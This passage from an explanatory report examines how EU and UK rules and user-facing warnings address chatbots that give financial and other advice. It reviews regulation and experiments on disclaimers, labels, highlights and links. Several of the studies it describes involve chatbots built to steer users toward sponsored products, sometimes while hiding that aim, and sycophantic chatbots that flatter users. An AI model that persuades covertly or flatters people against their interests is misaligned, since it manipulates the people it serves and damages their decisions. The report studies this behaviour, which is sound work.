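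The directive restricts the design of the screen too. Under Article 16e, financial firms must not design or operate an online interface in a way that deceives or manipulates customers or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Each member state has to adopt measures against at least one of three practices:

- making some choices more prominent than others
- repeatedly asking customers to make a choice they have already made
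- making it harder to leave a service than to join it

Unlike the articles on information, cancellation and explanations, this one applies even where other financial laws also apply, so it would protect the savings customer in Dublin even though she was buying a fund. It would clearly cover a screen that showed a large green button for the bank's own fund beside a small grey link to her savings account.

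It is less clear whether Article 16e covers a chatbot that steers customers through what it says. The chatbot is part of the interface, and the ban on manipulation is broad, but the three listed practices concern buttons, pop-ups and procedures. In the study by Wu and colleagues, models often recommended a sponsor's flight without misstating its price or times. To treat similar advice about financial products as manipulation, a regulator would have to examine many conversations, because a single answer could look reasonable.

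### Can a firm avoid liability for its chatbot?

A firm that puts a chatbot on its website is unlikely to escape liability by treating the chatbot as a separate party. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and lost. The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, so Jake Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless, that he had reasonably relied on the statement, and that he had lost money as a result.

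He succeeded on all five. The airline also cited its contract with passengers but did not supply the relevant terms, so the tribunal could not tell whether they would have helped. Decisions of this small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, so the case is best treated as an example of how a court might reason.

The reasoning works best when a chatbot gets a fact wrong, as Air Canada's did. The savings customer would have a harder case, because the bank's assistant could recommend the fund without saying anything false about it or her account. She would do better to argue that the bank failed to check whether the investment suited her.

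A disclaimer would probably not defeat that argument in the UK. The FCA's conduct rules forbid investment firms from excluding or restricting their duties to clients under financial regulation, so a bank cannot cancel its duty to give suitable advice by printing "check this before acting" under a recommendation. The warning could still matter in a dispute over whether the customer acted reasonably, particularly if the bank had used it to tell her that the assistant had no information about planned purchases.

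A bank cannot pass responsibility to the company that supplied its model. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the FCA holds firms responsible for AI services that third parties provide. The bank may have a claim against its supplier, but the customer does not have to find out which company caused the error.

People in the EU will soon have another way to claim compensation if defective software injures them. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who followed a health app's advice to stay at home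 during a medical emergency might be able to claim, but a saver who lost a house deposit could not.

### General chatbots and the edge of UK regulation

The savings customer's position would be weaker if she had asked a general chatbot instead of her bank. UK firms need the FCA's permission for activities inside the regulatory perimeter, which include advising people on the merits of particular investments. The FCA places general-purpose chatbots outside the perimeter, but probably not tools built to give financial advice.

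Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, discussed the limits of regulation with Parliament's Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports his view that regulation does not currently cover tools that give general information instead of an individual recommendation. This distinction works for a chatbot that explains what an index fund is, but it is harder to apply to one that reads a customer's bank statements and tells her to put £15,000 into a named fund, whatever its maker intended.

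Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny, though he accepts there are real legal complications. The definition of investment advice gives his challenge some support. Since 2018, advice from firms with the FCA's permission has generally counted as regulated only if it includes a personal recommendation. For a company without permission, advising on the merits of a particular investment can be enough. However, a court would have to decide whether a company that offers a general chatbot, perhaps from abroad, is in the business of advising on investments in the UK.

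The Mills Review, published in July 2026, found the overall regulatory framework sound but recommended looking again at this boundary. Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules to it.
4. Expand the AI Lab, where firms develop and test AI with the FCA's support.
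5. Lay the foundations for finance carried out by AI agents.
6. Use AI agents in the FCA's own supervision.
7. Develop a trusted public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

According to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the review's first recommendation is that within three to six months the FCA should examine the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose language models outside its regulatory perimeter. This would include how people use the models for savings, investments and pensions. Six months from publication on 6 July is early January 2027.

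The FCA responded on 19 October 2026 in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. In *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, Rusu (2026) announced that the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. The exception appears to be the public-interest service, since The Paypers reports that the FCA will build on existing projects instead of creating the new tool.

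The FCA did not propose to move the perimeter. COVER's *AI blurring the line between regulated and unregulated financial advice* quotes Rusu as wanting "not simply to expand our remit, but to make the existing boundary clearer". Six days earlier, Rathi had told the committee that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI. He accepted that the perimeter might eventually have to change, but said this was a question for society and Parliament. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed on 22 October that the FCA would not advocate new legislation.

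The FCA has a reasonable case for waiting. If it required permission for every chatbot that discusses investments, AI companies might block the subject altogether, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose useful explanations. Mills reports that only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice. But the delay leaves customers of general chatbots without a suitability check before they act or a formal route to compensation afterwards. Yonder/FCA found that most consumers do not realise this.

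The FCA gave banks and other regulated firms more detailed guidance on the same day. Its examples of good and poor practice include 20 short case studies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). They cover tools that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier or gives to staff to support their decisions. The guidance creates no new rules. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA expects human oversight to be meaningful "rather than treating it as a box-ticking exercise". The FCA also expects firms to explain the limits of their AI and, where appropriate, to test whether customers understand the explanation. Some firms had assumed their AI's output was clear without testing it on different groups of customers.

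Rules for AI agents are at an earlier stage. The FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies on a framework that would cover how an agent proves its identity, what authority a customer has given it, who is accountable and how it carries out transactions. EconoTimes reports that the FCA gave no deadline for the framework.

The FCA's immediate measure for general chatbots is a warning to users. Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when their systems generate financial information or advice, again without a deadline. OpenAI's finance feature already has a disclaimer. A provider that ignored the request would not break an FCA rule, because the FCA considers these chatbots outside its remit.

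## Do general warnings change what people decide?

The FCA has asked for clearer disclaimers, but these will protect people only if they change what people decide. Most experiments have found little sign that warnings do this, although some warnings make people trust a chatbot less. The main exception is a September 2026 study of political persuasion, in which a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's effect on people's opinions.

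### Few studies measure doubt or checking

The June 2026 review by Blanchard and colleagues lists 18 studies of people who used AI for tasks such as choosing a car, answering quiz questions or working out a diagnosis. According to its table, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification, two examined skepticism and none examined all three.

Asking people how they felt afterwards does not show how well they decided. In the study on choosing a car, participants found an AI search tool more satisfying than ordinary search even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

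Blanchard and colleagues concluded that general warnings are among the easiest safeguards to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. They offer a plausible reason. Someone using a company's assistant is trying to finish a task, and people rarely question whether a helpful partner is telling the truth unless something prompts them to. A general warning might prompt them, but it doesn't help them decide which answer to check or reduce the work of checking it.

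This conclusion rests on very few experiments. Only three of the 18 studies tested a general warning or disclaimer, and the review's discussion relies mainly on two. In one, Spearing and colleagues' measures against AI-generated misinformation made participants more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly weaken the effect of particular false claims. The other is a small trial with medical students. The review's table omits several larger experiments on books, flattery, politics and cars.

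### The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases each, all written so that either of two diagnoses could explain the symptoms. After choosing one, the student read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favor of the other and could switch. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

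The students changed 15.3% of their diagnoses without the notice and 15.9% with it. This difference is far from statistically significant, meaning chance could easily have produced it even if the notice had no effect. But a small study can miss a real effect, so the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) is more informative than the label "not significant".

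In this trial, Kıyak and colleagues estimated that the notice multiplied the odds of changing a diagnosis by 1.09, with a very wide interval from 0.46 to 2.59. If 15.3% of diagnoses are changed without the notice, those limits correspond to roughly 8% and 32% with it. The notice might have halved the influence of the advice or doubled it, so the claim in the paper's title that such warnings fail is stronger than the data support.

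The advice also had little influence that the notice could reduce. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means following it completely, the students gave it an average weight of 0.15, compared with 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already thought so little of ChatGPT's diagnoses that another reason for caution made no difference. A notice may have more effect on a customer who trusts her bank's assistant.

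The notice may have made some students think harder. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference was not quite statistically significant. Since both diagnoses were defensible, the trial could not test whether the notice helped anyone avoid a mistake.

### A warning about sponsored books

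*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested a warning about steering. The researchers asked 2,012 frequent ebook readers to choose a book from a real catalogue of Kindle titles. Readers could keep the book or exchange it for a $1 bonus. The researchers picked a fifth of the books at random to count as sponsored, and randomly assigned each reader to one of five versions of the shop.

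In the version with a warning, participants learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label beside it. The table also gives a detection score, which is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias score zero.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book (95% interval) | Detection score |
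|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% (18.3–26.5) | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% (22.5–31.2) | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% (56.4–65.9) | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% (50.6–60.4) | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% (35.9–45.5) | 9.5% |

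Choosing at random would have led people to pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, so the search page hardly influenced their choices. People picked sponsored books nearly three times as often with the persuasive chatbot as with the search page. Results did not differ significantly among the five language models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report imply an interval of roughly −12 to +1 points, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Persuasion had raised the rate of sponsored choices by 34.4 points over the neutral chatbot, so the best estimate is that the warning and labels undid about a sixth of that increase. The data are compatible with anything from no protection to undoing about a third. This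 estimate is much more precise than the medical trial's. It rules out a full return to the choices people would have made without persuasion, but a modest benefit remains quite possible.

The investors in Greubel and colleagues' study also showed no detectable response when they learned that the bank could gain from their choice. The book experiment combined a general warning with labels that identified the sponsored products, so vague wording alone cannot explain the small effect.

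The warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but 35.1% is still low for people who were shown the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have counted sponsorship as bias, so the score may understate how many noticed the labels. Without a warning, people mainly struggled to notice any bias. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any, but those who did could usually name the promoted books.

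Participants chose between their book and the $1, then made the same choice again after the researchers told them in a debriefing which books were sponsored. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot, including the group that had seen the warning. If that group had already taken the sponsorship into account, hearing about it again should have mattered less. Some participants in that group had probably seen the warning without applying it to their own choice, although the debriefing also gave them new information about the experiment's purpose.

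The researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were as good as the others. A reader could notice the label and still have good reason to choose the book. The experiment measured how far the chatbot could redirect people, and such redirection matters more when the sponsored product is a fund with high fees.

The chatbot that hid its intentions persuaded fewer people but was harder to detect, so a company that wanted to steer customers would have to choose between influence and secrecy. Nobody has tested whether a warning would be more useful against the secretive version, which gives customers fewer clues.

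### Labels on a flattering chatbot

A recommendation can also mislead a customer by reinforcing what she already believes. Researchers call an AI system sycophantic if it tends to flatter users and support them even when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to repair it. They also trusted the chatbot more than a less flattering one and were more inclined to use it again. The flattering answers mentioned the other person less often, so participants may have focused more on their own side.

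The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports experiments with 2,405 people in which a single flattering conversation reduced willingness to apologise or resolve a conflict by up to 28%. Telling participants that a response came from an AI made no difference.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, then tested stronger labels. Their 2,610 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat the participant's actions as reasonable. The conversation lasted eight turns. One group saw no label, and the other three saw a banner above the whole conversation:

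- The basic label read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The flattery label added that the chatbot might agree with and validate users even when they were wrong.
- The harm label included the flattery warning and added that such behaviour had damaged people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and judged whether they had been in the right and whether they should apologise or do something else to repair the conflict. The table gives differences from the no-label group in standard deviations, so that results on different scales can be compared. An effect of 0.2 usually counts as small.

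| Label | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief in being right (95% interval) | Willingness to repair the conflict (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No significant change | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Flattery | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Harm | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

The basic label had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The two stronger labels made the chatbot seem less trustworthy and objective, and people less inclined to use it again. But neither significantly changed how people judged their own behaviour or what they intended to do about it.

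Before running the experiment, the researchers decided that an improvement below 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would treat a label as ineffective only if its interval excluded an improvement of that size. By this test, the basic and harm labels were ineffective at making people more willing to repair the conflict. The flattery label's interval reaches 0.17, so its effect on willingness to repair is unresolved. For belief in being right, the intervals for both of the stronger labels also include a worthwhile improvement.

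The paper's title is therefore too definite, though the conclusion in its abstract, that the labels do not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence, is more cautious. The labels' effects on trust and influence also differ less than they first appear to. Both stronger labels significantly reduced trust in the chatbot's competence, by 0.11, and reduced people's belief that they were right by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, though that reduction was not significant. The harm label gives better evidence of a difference, because it lowered moral trust by 0.16 but barely changed willingness to repair the conflict.

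Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The labels may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while flattery may work by making them feel understood, and none of the labels reduced that feeling. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. A label may also give people a false sense that they understand the system and can handle it. The experiment did not test these explanations against one another.

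All the participants used the flattering chatbot, so the experiment cannot show what fraction of its influence the labels removed. The results also may not apply to an ordinary assistant, whose flattery comes mixed with useful information. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered participants and gave them more arguments for whatever they were already inclined to do. On average, its advice still moved them away from their initial leanings, contrary to the predictions of most experts in an accompanying survey. More sycophantic versions had a weaker moderating effect. A bank's assistant might flatter a customer who likes risky shares and still give her enough information to make her more cautious.

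### A warning that reduced persuasion

The evidence against the pessimistic view comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, talked to a chatbot that tried to change it, and gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued against their starting position, or in a random direction if they started near the middle of the scale.

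Before the conversation, some participants read a paragraph warning that large language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that they sometimes make honest mistakes. It also warned that someone can prompt these models to persuade or manipulate, and that they may then emphasise one side of an issue. The paragraph did not say whether the chatbot in the experiment had such instructions.

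The first experiment had 1,992 participants, who discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The warning reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.89. In the second, 1,216 participants discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The same warning reduced the effect by 3.23 points, but the interval ran from slightly below zero to 6.51, so this result alone narrowly missed significance. In a third group, which also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, the reduction was 3.50 points, nearly the same as with the general warning.

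Orchinik and Rand combined their two experiments and estimate that warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1% (interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone reduced it by 45.9%. This is much stronger evidence that warnings have an effect than any of the other studies offers that they have none. The researchers preregistered both experiments and report that they ran no other studies of such warnings on political persuasion, so they did not leave out unsuccessful attempts.

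The reduction of about half was smaller in points than it may sound. Without a warning, opinions moved an average of 8.4 points in the direction the chatbot argued for. When the researchers combined the reductions in points instead of percentages, the warnings prevented about 2 points of movement. Dividing 2 by 8.4 does not give 48% because the two calculations weight the topics differently. A person at 30 on the scale might have moved to 36 instead of 38. That difference would matter across an electorate but might not change any one person's vote.

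The study has not yet been peer-reviewed. In the second experiment, 7.9% of the unwarned group dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% and 11.6% of the two warned groups. Uneven dropout can bias a comparison, but the differences were not significant, and leaving out the group with the highest dropout rate barely changed the combined estimate. Nearly all the measures were opinions. The housing experiment included a choice of which non-profit should receive $100, but this was one of five answers that the researchers averaged into a single score.

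### Why did that warning work?

The political warning undid at least a third of the persuasion, and probably about half, while the warning and labels on books undid at most about a third. Chance alone probably does not explain this difference. The experiments differed in their wording, their task and how the researchers measured influence.

The political warning described a chatbot that would select facts to support one side, so people could look for missing arguments during the conversation. The notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes prepares people for accidental errors, and the basic AI label doesn't prepare them for any specific problem.

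Another study of political messages supports this explanation. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports research from *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing drugs. The researchers attributed each argument to an AI or a human expert, or gave no source. Support for the policies rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the labels. More than 90% of people who saw a label believed it, so they had noticed it but did not treat AI authorship as a reason to resist. However, these participants read a fixed message instead of having a conversation, so this study differs from Orchinik and Rand's in more than the wording.

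A stated motive can't be enough by itself either, because the warned book buyers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products. Their task was different, though. Someone with a political opinion can resist a chatbot by keeping that opinion, but the book buyers had to choose something from a large catalogue, and few would have started with a favourite. In the flattery experiment, resisting meant giving up a view that the participant shared with the chatbot.

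Warnings may therefore help most when the software is used to change a position people already hold. That idea fits the results, but nobody has tested it by giving the same warning in all three situations. The medical students had already chosen a diagnosis, but so few of them changed it that the trial provides little evidence either way.

The savings customer could face two of these situations in one conversation. When the assistant urges her to move £15,000 out of her savings account, she already has an arrangement to defend, and a warning about motives might help her keep it. Once she has decided to invest and asks which fund to buy, her situation is more like that of the book buyers.

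The measures also differed in sensitivity. A 100-point opinion scale can register a shift of 2 points, whereas a choice between books changes only if the warning shifts someone's opinion enough to make them pick a different one. A warning could therefore make many people slightly more cautious without changing many purchases.

### A label that changed real shopping behaviour

The small effects on stated opinions may not hold when people spend a lot of money. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a large field experiment with an Asian car-sales website, where the cars cost about $62,000 on average. Heeseung Andrew Lee presented the experiment at a US Federal Trade Commission conference. From November 2024 to August 2025, the researchers randomly divided 152,634 users into seven groups of between 21,000 and 23,000. One group saw no summary of customers' reviews.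 The other six saw a summary that covered either strengths and weaknesses or only strengths, with a label attributing it to AI, a label attributing it to a human editor, or no label.

| Content of the summary | Label | Requests for a dealer appointment | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | None | 1,741 | 60 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | None | 1,752 | 70 |
| Strengths and weaknesses | Human editor | 1,709 | 97 |
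| Strengths and weaknesses | AI | 2,164 | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 1,934 | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 1,905 | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 1,768 | 87 |

When the summary included weaknesses, the AI label increased requests for appointments and reduced purchases, and the researchers found both effects significant. Purchases were about 48% lower than with the same summary without a label, after adjusting for the slightly different group sizes. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few sales, with a rough interval of 22% to 65% calculated from the counts.

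The label had a different effect on summaries that covered only strengths. It reduced appointments but left purchases almost unchanged, at 87 compared with 85. The presentation says the label boosted purchases in this case, but those two numbers do not support that claim.

Choi and colleagues suggest that the label made the summaries more credible because shoppers assumed an AI had read a huge number of reviews. In their account, believing the strengths in the summaries encouraged shoppers to see a dealer, but believing the weaknesses put them off when they had to commit $62,000. The effect was stronger for cars with more reviews, which fits this account, but the presentation includes no direct measure of what shoppers believed.

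If that account is right, an AI label can make people rely more on the content it accompanies, which is the opposite of what a general warning is meant to do. The experiment also shows that a few words can change a real decision, so the null results for AI labels elsewhere do not justify assuming that a label is harmless or irrelevant.

It is harder to tell whether the label helped anyone. Some people may have avoided a car that was wrong for them, while others may have passed up a good one because a minor weakness seemed more serious than it was. The extra dealer appointments could mean that people checked more, although dealers also want to make a sale. The label disclosed who had written the summary but didn't mention possible errors, so the experiment tested only the simplest kind of general warning.

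### Changed trust and changed decisions

The experiments suggest that asking customers how much they trust the assistant could mislead a bank, in either direction, about whether a warning works. The stronger labels on the flattering chatbot lowered trust without reliably changing what people intended to do. A bank that saw a similar fall in trust might conclude that the warning had protected its customers.

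Orchinik and Rand found the reverse, that their warning reduced persuasion but did not significantly change trust in generative AI. Trust fell by 0.83 points out of 100, with an interval from a fall of 2.35 to a rise of 0.69. A bank that judged its warning by a similar question about trust might discard one that worked. However, Ibrahim and colleagues asked about trust in the chatbot that participants had just used, while Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general. Someone can become wary of one conversation without changing their opinion of the technology.

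Decisions can also change when people receive no warning and their trust stays the same, as happened when a chatbot used investors' personal details to argue for its ranking of companies. Rahman and colleagues point out that lower trust ratings would at least have been evidence that participants had recognised the influence and objected to it.

A better test would randomly show the warning to some customers and record what they did, including whether they opened a source or changed an answer. Blanchard and colleagues recommend tracking such actions as a more direct measure of checking than satisfaction or confidence.

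### Would a warning also put people off good advice?

Most of these experiments cannot show whether warnings help people tell good recommendations from bad ones, because they did not compare the two. The medical students had two defensible diagnoses, the sponsored books were no worse than the others, and political opinions have no correct answer. Everyone in the flattery experiment received one-sided support. Orchinik and Rand acknowledge that a warning should ideally make people more discerning instead of uniformly skeptical, and that researchers still need to test its effect on beneficial persuasion.

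A bank therefore cannot work out when a warning is worthwhile. The earlier cost calculation assumed that a warning stopped 10% of wrong recommendations and 0.5% of good ones. The best estimate from the book experiment is that the warning and labels cut the number of sponsored choices by 9%, but the sponsored books were not wrong recommendations. The share of good recommendations that a warning stops is even harder to estimate. If a warning stopped equal shares of good and bad advice, then at a bank whose recommendations were right 98% of the time, it would stop 49 good decisions for every bad one.

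A better test could use the two index funds from Greubel and colleagues' experiment and show some investors the political warning before they choose. Researchers could then count how many bad choices the warning prevented and how often it led people to reject good advice.

### None of the experiments used customers' private records

None of the recommendations in these experiments were based on bank balances, medical files or order histories. The participants with personal conflicts came closest to supplying confidential data, because they told the chatbot about real and sometimes painful events. But they chose what to reveal during the conversation, and the chatbot had no earlier information about them. The car website had users' browsing and purchase histories, which the researchers used in their analysis, but it did not use them to write the summaries.

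The results therefore do not show how much a warning would affect a customer whose bank already has years of her transactions. An accurate summary of her finances might make a notice about errors seem less relevant, or it might help by giving her familiar facts to check.

A warning's effect may also change as people gain experience with the advice. Participants saw a warning during one short session, whereas a banking customer could see the same sentence every week beside advice that had always seemed correct. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether a warning keeps working under those conditions.

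## Do specific cues, delays and confirmation prompts work better?

A general warning leaves the customer to work out which answer to check. Other designs give her more help by stating how often the software is wrong, highlighting a doubtful figure, linking to a source, or making her think before she sees or approves a recommendation. Several of these designs have reduced overreliance in experiments, mostly on tasks where people could find the right answer quickly. Some have also led people to reject good advice.

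### Stating how often the software is wrong

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants in a pretend medical task to decide whether patients had a disease by looking at invented tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the colour with more cells determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples and was wrong about ten, all of which had the same mix of colours.

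The first experiment had 175 university students in three groups. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the third got no figure. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the first group made mistakes 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%.

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising accuracy, but their evidence is thin. The group that read "20% wrong" did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the assisted samples. The two groups given a figure did not differ significantly. A bank loses nothing by printing "2 in 100 are wrong" instead of "98 in 100 are right", but it has little reason to expect the wording to make much difference.

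The students' own estimates of the error rate show why such a figure has limited use. The true rate was about 17%. The group given no figure made the closest estimate, 22%, but followed the wrong advice most often. These students knew roughly how many recommendations were wrong but did not reliably spot which ones.

The second experiment replaced the figure with a general statement that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Among 198 people recruited online, this cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. A third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and found almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. Participants got 32% of the misleading samples wrong with the warning and 35% without it. A group that worked without the AI got 4% of the same samples wrong.

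The researchers then switched the AI off and had everyone continue alone. The warned group now made mistakes 15% of the time, the unwarned group 24%, and the group that had never had the AI 6%. Vicente and Matute infer that the warning had stopped people from learning the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so the evidence for this inference is weak.

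Many of these participants followed advice that contradicted what they could see on the screen. A bank customer has less information to check advice against, because she can't determine from her screen whether a fund suits her.

### Highlighting the doubtful figure

A highlight can direct the customer to a particular part of an answer. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking people to choose between two cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length.

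The first experiment compared an ordinary search engine with an AI search tool running on GPT-3.5. The 90 participants took about 1.6 minutes per choice with the AI tool and 3.4 minutes with the search engine, and were similarly accurate on the easy comparisons. In the last comparison, the AI tool tended to report one car's cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. The right car was chosen by 47% of AI tool users and 93% of search engine users. Nobody who received the wrong figure asked about it again.

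The second experiment gave 120 people an AI tool based on GPT-3, an even older model. The researchers could see the probability GPT-3 assigned to each small piece of text it wrote. The tool highlighted a measurement in red if the model had given its key digits a probability of 50% or less. One group saw only red highlights, another also saw green highlights on the other measurements, and a third saw no highlights.

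On the comparison that the tool was likely to get wrong, 26% of people who saw no colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was high in all three groups.

An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports how many people asked a useful follow-up question, among those who had requested the whole comparison in their first query. Without colour highlights, 2 of 19 did so when the answer was wrong, the same number as when the previous answer had been right. With highlights, 15 of 31 did so when the answer was wrong, compared with 5 of 24 when the previous answer had been right. The highlights therefore led people to check more when the answer was wrong, which a general warning cannot do.

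Participants' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly with or without the colours, so trust ratings would have missed this improvement.

The conditions were unusually favourable. The researchers had given the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query in the last comparison, so the red highlights tended to fall on real errors, and people could usually correct those errors by asking the same tool again. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

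A real assistant can also give a wrong answer with high confidence, and it would then leave that answer unhighlighted or even highlight it in green. Both models date from spring 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

### Links and explanations

Chatbots usually support their answers with a few sentences of explanation, and often with links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) varied the two independently. The researchers gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers had prepared them in the summer of 2024 with GPT-4o and the AI search engine Perplexity. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

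| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so people agreed with the bare answers more often when those answers were wrong. The useful comparison is therefore down each column. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

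How the researchers produced the explanations helps account for this. For each question, they asked the model why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph for each. Readers can judge whether a paragraph sounds sensible, but they have to check its facts elsewhere. The explanations also made people feel less need to check. When the AI was wrong, 65% of people would have asked a follow-up question after an answer alone, but only 28% after an answer with an explanation.

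According to Blanchard and colleagues, a link to a source reduces the effort of checking an answer, whereas an explanation can make the answer feel complete without making it any easier to evaluate.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

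The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that false or broken sources might do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Removing every explanation for this reason would be a mistake. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, they would answer about 74% of the questions correctly with explanations and links, and 69% with links alone. With links alone, people would follow fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also fewer of its right ones. A bank might still prefer links alone for decisions where following bad advice does far more damage than missing good advice.

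Explanations can also expose an error by contradicting themselves. Theta's answer to one question was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People agreed with these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions arose by chance in particular questions, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions, which would help people who miss or ignore them.

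### Making people think first

Links and highlights work only if people stop to use them. A designer can instead arrange the screen so that people have to pause or decide something for themselves. Researchers call these arrangements cognitive forcing functions, and versions of them existed in health care and elsewhere before Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They tested three:

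- People saw the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of them also showed how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure.

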